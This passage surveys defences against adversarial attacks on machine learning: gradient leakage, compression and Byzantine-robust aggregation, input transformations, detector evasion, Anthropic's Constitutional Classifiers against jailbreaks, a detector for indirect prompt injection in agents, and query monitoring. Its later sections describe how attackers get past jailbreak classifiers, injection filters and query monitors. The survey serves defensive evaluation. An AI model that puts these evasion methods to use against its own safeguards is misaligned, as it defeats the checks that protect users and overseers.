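*Deep Leakage from Gradients* describes an attack that reconstructs training pictures by searching for an input whose gradient matches the one a client sent. If the client sets the smallest entries to zero, the search has less to match. Zeroing 1–10% of the entries had almost no effect on the attack, zeroing 20% left visible flaws in the recovered pictures, and zeroing more made them unrecognisable. By this standard, top-1% sparsification, which zeroes 99% of the entries, would be very safe.

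Later work found higher thresholds. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023) cites a study in which removing gradient entries helped only when more than 40% were removed on MNIST, 50% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on LFW, a set of face photographs. Attackers could therefore recover data from gradients that would have counted as safe in the original test. A threshold measured with one attack and dataset may not hold for others, though these figures don't show that removing 99% is unsafe. Error feedback could also weaken the protection, since it sends much of the discarded information in later rounds.

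### Why compression conflicts with robust aggregation

Compression makes robust aggregation harder because robust aggregation relies on detecting outliers, and compression makes honest updates differ from one another. In random-k sparsification, for example, each client sends k of its update's d entries, chosen at random, and multiplies them by d/k so that the message equals the full update on average.

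Suppose four honest clients all have the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1). Each sends one entry multiplied by four, and they happen to choose different entries. A malicious client sends −1 for the first entry. The server receives:

- (4, 0, 0, 0)
- (0, 4, 0, 0)
- (0, 0, 4, 0)
- (0, 0, 0, 4)
- (−1, 0, 0, 0), from the malicious client

The plain average is (0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), which is close to the true gradient. The median is zero for every parameter, so the model doesn't move at all. Krum does worse because it selects the malicious message. The squared distance between any two honest messages is 32, but the squared distance from the malicious message to three of them is only 17. The malicious message therefore has the lowest score, 34, while the honest messages score at least 49. Without compression, the honest updates would have been identical and both rules would have returned the true gradient.

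The expected squared error of random-k is d/k − 1 times the squared length of the gradient, which is nine times if clients send a tenth of the entries. Zhu and Ling proved that with plain averaging and no attackers, this kind of error requires the server to take smaller steps but doesn't increase their upper bound on the final error. With the geometric median, the bound includes a term proportional to the compression error. That term is almost three times as large when 20 of 70 clients are malicious as when none are.

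Their remedy, BROADCAST, compresses only the difference between each gradient and a reference vector that the client and server both keep up to date. The differences shrink as training settles, and so does the compression error. In their tests, BROADCAST withstood all three attacks even when clients sent only a tenth of the entries. However, the proof requires such a small compression error that clients using random-k would have to send more than 99% of the entries.

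### A method designed for both

Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, avoid much of this conflict by having all clients send the same entries. Their method, RoSDHB, works as follows:

1. The server picks k positions at random and tells every client which ones to send.
2. Each client sends its gradient's values at those positions.
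3. The server multiplies the values by d/k and adds them to a running average for that client.
4. The server applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to the running averages and updates the model.

In the example, all four honest clients would now send (4, 0, 0, 0), and the malicious message would stand out. The running averages smooth out the effect of sending different entries in different rounds. Clients also don't need to send the entries' positions, because the server already has them.

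In the simplest case, where the honest clients' gradients never differ by more than a fixed amount, the guarantee limits the expected squared gradient of their average loss to the order of

α/T + κG²

Here α is d/k, T is the number of rounds, κ is the aggregation rule's rating as before, and G² again bounds how far the honest gradients lie from their average. Compression doesn't affect the second term, so it slows training without raising the error that remains at the end. But if clients send a tenth of the entries, the first term takes ten times as many rounds to reach the same size, so the guarantee doesn't imply any saving in total upload. It also assumes a smooth loss, very small steps and gradients computed on each client's full dataset.

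The experiments do show savings in communication. Gupta and colleagues used ten honest clients and compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, a leading earlier method from *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (2023). On MNIST, when clients sent a tenth of the entries or fewer, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy and the earlier method about 88.5%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were over 70% and about 44%. These are all clean accuracies, and the CIFAR-10 runs used small batches, which the proof doesn't cover.

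### Compression during adversarial training

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, measured the effect of compression on resistance to evasion directly. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet across six machines and quantised the gradients that the machines exchanged. The budget was 2/255, half the usual one for ImageNet, and robust accuracy is under a ten-step PGD attack:

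| Bits per value | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training | Clean, FGSM training | Robust, FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63.75% | 38.45% | 58.02% | 40.27% |
| 16 | 61.77% | 38.40% | 54.71% | 39.29% |
| 8 | 56.53% | 37.90% | 50.11% | 36.38% |
| 8, in both directions | 53.09% | 34.59% | 48.27% | 33.20% |

The researchers emphasise that 8-bit gradients lowered robust accuracy by only 0.55 points with PGD training, about as much as it varied between runs. But clean accuracy fell by 7.2 points. Communication time fell from 898 to 592 seconds per pass through the data, which saved about 16% of the total training time. Compressing in both directions sent the least data but took 1,091 seconds, longer than no compression, partly because it used a different communication protocol.

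These machines formed a single cluster with no malicious members. Few studies seem to have measured compressed updates in federated adversarial training. Related studies deal with other practical limits. *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021) considers training with few communication rounds, and Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FedProphet*, cut the memory clients need by 80%.

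A useful experiment would train the same network on the same uneven client data with and without compression, and with and without adversarial examples. Comparing runs after equal numbers of rounds would show how much compression reduces accuracy, and comparing them after equal amounts of uploaded data would show whether the smaller uploads justify that loss. Each comparison would need both plain averaging and a robust aggregation rule, first with only honest clients and then with some malicious clients that try to remove robustness. The results would need to include clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, and accuracy under transferred attacks in case malicious clients had introduced gradient masking.

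## What can input validation catch?

Input validation reliably catches inputs that break a fixed rule, such as a network record that lists two protocols at once. It is much less reliable against valid inputs with small, well-chosen changes, because an attacker who knows about the check can search for an input that passes it.

| Kind of check | Example | What it excludes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
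| Format and range | A colour value must lie between 0 and 255 | Malformed inputs and impossible values | Any altered input with permitted values |
| Feasibility rules | A UDP record can't have a TCP connection state | Combinations that can't occur | Possible but misleading combinations |
| Transformations | Round or blur every picture | Changes that depend on exact pixel values | Changes that survive the rounding or blurring |
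| Detectors | Reject a prompt that looks like a jailbreak | Attacks similar to known ones | Attacks that look harmless to the detector |

### Impossible records

Range checks do almost nothing against PGD on images, because the attack can easily stay between 0 and 255. They matter more for tabular data. A network record might store the protocol in three columns, one each for TCP, UDP and ICMP, with a 1 in the right column and 0 in the others. An attack designed for images treats these columns like pixel values and may set them to 0.4, 0.9 and −2.

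Suppose a network record uses 13 columns to store the protocol and connection state, one for each of three protocols and ten states. A correctly formatted record has a 1 in one protocol column and one state column, and 0 in the rest. Without checks, an attacker can put any numbers in these columns. A format check leaves 3 × 10 = 30 combinations. If seven of the states exist only for TCP, a feasibility rule that rejects impossible pairs of protocol and state cuts this to 7 + 3 × 3 = 16. An attacker whose exploit needs TCP can use only ten of these.

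*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of format rules on an intrusion detector built from decision trees, which used bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state as features. HopSkipJump, a query-based attack designed for images, changed the detector's answer on 81.8% of 1,000 records, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold 0 or 1. When the researchers forced the altered records back into a valid format, the share of changed answers fell to 42.9%. For a similar attack, it fell from 68.8% to 9.4%.

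These drops exaggerate the protection, because the researchers applied the rules only after each attack had finished. An attacker would search among valid records from the start. A2PM, an attack method for tabular data, stayed within the rules and still changed 89.2% of the model's answers, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%. It took 0.17 seconds for all 1,000 records.

A defender who tests only with picture attacks could therefore be badly misled. Silva and colleagues give models a robustness score from 0 to 100 that discounts impossible records. In the worst case, one detector scored 73 against the original picture attacks and 13 against attacks that kept to the rules. Stricter rules about how features depend on one another might exclude some of A2PM's records too, but the researchers leave such rules to future work.

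### Removing small changes

Feature squeezing reduces the detail in an input, for example by rounding an image's colours to fewer levels. The defender can classify the squeezed image, or compare the model's outputs before and after squeezing and reject the image if they differ too much.

Rounding input values to fewer levels does little to weaken an attack on a linear classifier. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8 and the original values are spread evenly, the attacker can push about 22% of them over a rounding threshold in the desired direction. Rounding enlarges the change to these values from 8 to 36 and cancels the change to the rest. The average change is still 0.22 × 36, or about 8, so the attack would be about as strong as before. Rounding works better against attacks on neural networks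 when the attacks don't account for it, because they often depend on a precise pattern that rounding disturbs.

JPEG compression also relies on rounding. It divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and usually rounds the amounts of the finest patterns most coarsely. The rounding causes gradient masking in both methods, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated both in 2018 with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

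Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image to mask the attacker's change, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also more of the image. In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim tested the method with attacks that followed the gradient through the denoising steps and averaged it over the random noise. They found the method much less robust than it had appeared in earlier tests.

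A simple filter can offer almost no protection by itself. Stalder and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with their edge-preserving filter, and its accuracy was 1.0% under an L∞ attack of about 8/255. Adding random noise before the filter raised this to 36.5%, but an attack that averaged the gradient over the noise cut it to 18.9%.

### Dithering for models that nobody wants to retrain

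In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) propose dithering input pictures to protect vision foundation models, large networks that turn pictures into features for many different tasks. One network may serve image search, classification and depth estimation, so a picture that fools it can cause errors in all three. Adversarial training would mean repeating a very expensive training run. If the network also supplies a language model with visual input, changing its weights could make its features incompatible with that model. Dithering avoids both the retraining and the incompatibility because it changes only the picture.

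Floyd–Steinberg dithering rounds one pixel at a time and passes the rounding error on to neighbours not yet rounded. Suppose five pixels in a row have the value 0.6, the permitted levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and each error goes entirely to the next pixel. The results are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.6. Plain rounding would give 0.5 every time. Dithering breaks up fine patterns but preserves the average shade of an area. Belousov and colleagues then blur the picture to smooth out the speckles.

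The table shows classification accuracy for DINOv2, a widely used foundation model, under attacks with an L∞ budget of 3/255. The SIA attack averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the picture so that its changes survive processing. The informed version also rounds the picture while computing the attack.

| Transformation | Clean | PGD | SIA | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | – |
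| JPEG | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% | – |
| Blur | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Diffusion, high noise | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% | – |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

JPEG's fall from 52.7% to 2.8% shows that a good result against plain PGD is weak evidence that a transformation works. Dithering with blur did as well as high-noise diffusion under SIA and reduced clean accuracy much less.

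The informed attack is a weak test, though. A blur is a weighted average, so a gradient passes through it exactly, and an attack that accounted for it should have done far more damage to the blur-only defence. That defence's score of 67.4% suggests that the attack did not account for the blur. Some settings of the informed attack also worked badly in general. When the attack rounded the picture at every step, accuracy was as high as 91.6% even with no defence. The true robustness of dithering with blur is probably well below 77.3%.

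### Why attacks are hard to detect

Detectors can be evaded, even though flagging an adversarial input sounds easier than classifying it correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than previously believed even when the attacker didn't know about them. When the attacker knew everything about the detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

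One of the ten detectors gives a digit classifier an eleventh class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of attacks computed on the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. A separate detector network gave similar results, because an attacker can treat the classifier and detector as one network with an extra class to avoid. On CIFAR-10, detecting even 70% of attacks by an attacker unaware of the detector meant rejecting 40% of normal images.

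Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason for this difficulty. Call a detector robust on a picture if it classifies the unaltered picture correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects the input. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust to changes of up to ε/2:

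1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within a distance of ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that input's label.

The search must succeed, because the original picture is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector correctly labels every input it accepts in that range.

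The construction is impractical because nobody knows an efficient way to carry out the search for a large neural network, but it is useful as a plausibility check. If a CIFAR-10 detector is claimed to have 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, the theorem implies that a very slow classifier trained on the same data could reach 90% at 4/255. The best real classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79% at the time. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

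This check doesn't prove a claim false, because it assumes that robustness is limited mainly by data rather than by computation. The construction adds no data, but if a slow search could still make classifiers much more robust, the detectors' claims would be less surprising.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector robust at ε. Computation aside, the option to reject therefore doubles the budget a model can withstand. Limits on classifiers carry over in the same way. If no classifier can be both accurate and robust at a budget of 0.19, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, no detector can be at 0.38. (Tramèr's paper gives half the budget here instead of double, which seems to be a slip.)

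### When most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a million inputs include 100 attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but flags 1% of normal inputs. It raises 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. At a minute per alert, a person would need 168 hours to check them all. If the system blocks flagged inputs automatically, it turns away about 105 legitimate inputs for every attack it stops.

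For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. A second detector that checks only the flagged inputs can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 attacks and 100 normal inputs would remain flagged. In practice, two detectors often misclassify the same inputs, so the gain is smaller.

### Constitutional Classifiers

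*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply during generation and can stop it partway.

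The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a field. In the human test, an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No submitted attack got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the version tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

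A later version was much more practical. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. But Sharma and colleagues tested this version only with automated attacks, so the evidence that the defence resists human attackers comes from a different system than the evidence of low overhead. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

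*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which evaluates each reply together with its prompt because a reply can look harmless when read alone. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's own activations, screens all traffic with almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

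The researchers compared four designs. An attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
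| Prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in added compute. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1%. It also claims an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The researchers' own version of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third.

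The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker, because it is based on a single vulnerability. At the rate found in the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. No participant found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-stage system that lacked a probe either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

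A refusal rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals per million requests. If only 100 of the million were attacks, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

### Detecting malicious instructions

An indirect prompt injection can look just like a legitimate request, so Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik's detector, CAD, assesses each sentence in context (*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, August 2026). It uses the sentence's embedding and how much the embedding of the user's request and the whole document changes when the sentence is left out. CAD deletes suspicious sentences before the agent reads the document.

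The table gives results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in areas such as banking and messaging. The fixed attack uses one standard wording, while the adaptive attack, AutoDojo, repeatedly rewrites the injection against each defence. CAD had no adversarial training in this test.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
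|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| Progent | 62.0% | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

PIGuard and CAD both looked perfect against the fixed attack, which fits the warning in *The Attacker Moves Second* about tests that don't adapt. CAD held up far better than the other filters, but it didn't beat Progent, which limits what the agent may do and let the agent complete more tasks. CAD's advantage was clearer on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks and unfamiliar tools. The agent completed 36.7% of those tasks with CAD and 6.7% with Progent, while adaptive attacks succeeded 8.6% and 8.2% of the time, respectively. CAD added at most about 5% to the average running time.

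Liu and colleagues then tried two kinds of adversarial training. One takes an FGSM step in the space of embeddings, and the other has a language model paraphrase the malicious instructions. A setting α controls how much the altered examples count:

loss = α · (loss on altered documents) + (1 − α) · (loss on original documents)

On AgentDojo, this could reduce adaptive attack success to zero with a modest loss of completed tasks. The two kinds of training did about equally well, even though the altered embeddings need not match any real text. This helps defenders because the embedding method needs less computation.

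The best α varied a lot. Training helped on banking tasks while leaving the agent almost as useful, but on GitHub tasks it prevented few attacks and made the agent much less useful. The published curves show the settings that did best in testing, so a company choosing α in advance might do worse. CAD also has to delete a whole sentence, including any useful information in the same sentence as an instruction.

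### Watching for repeated probing

A black-box attacker usually has to send many inputs before finding one that works. HopSkipJump, for example, sends altered versions of the same input and watches for changes in the answer. Query monitoring stores a short fingerprint of each recent input and raises an alarm when one account sends too many similar ones. If the limit is 50, a 1,000-query attack needs at least 20 accounts.

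A limit on similar queries makes attacks harder, but attackers can stay below it by using many accounts or spreading their queries over weeks. They can also vary parts of the input that don't affect the answer, so that the queries' fingerprints no longer match. A stricter limit would catch more of these attacks but would also flag normal use, such as consecutive frames from a security camera, which are nearly identical. The defender also has to keep records of what users send, which may be private.

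Monitoring can't detect attempts an attacker makes on a copy of the model or a substitute. The queries used to train a substitute don't have to resemble one another, so they may not raise an alarm either. The finished attack then arrives as a single new input.
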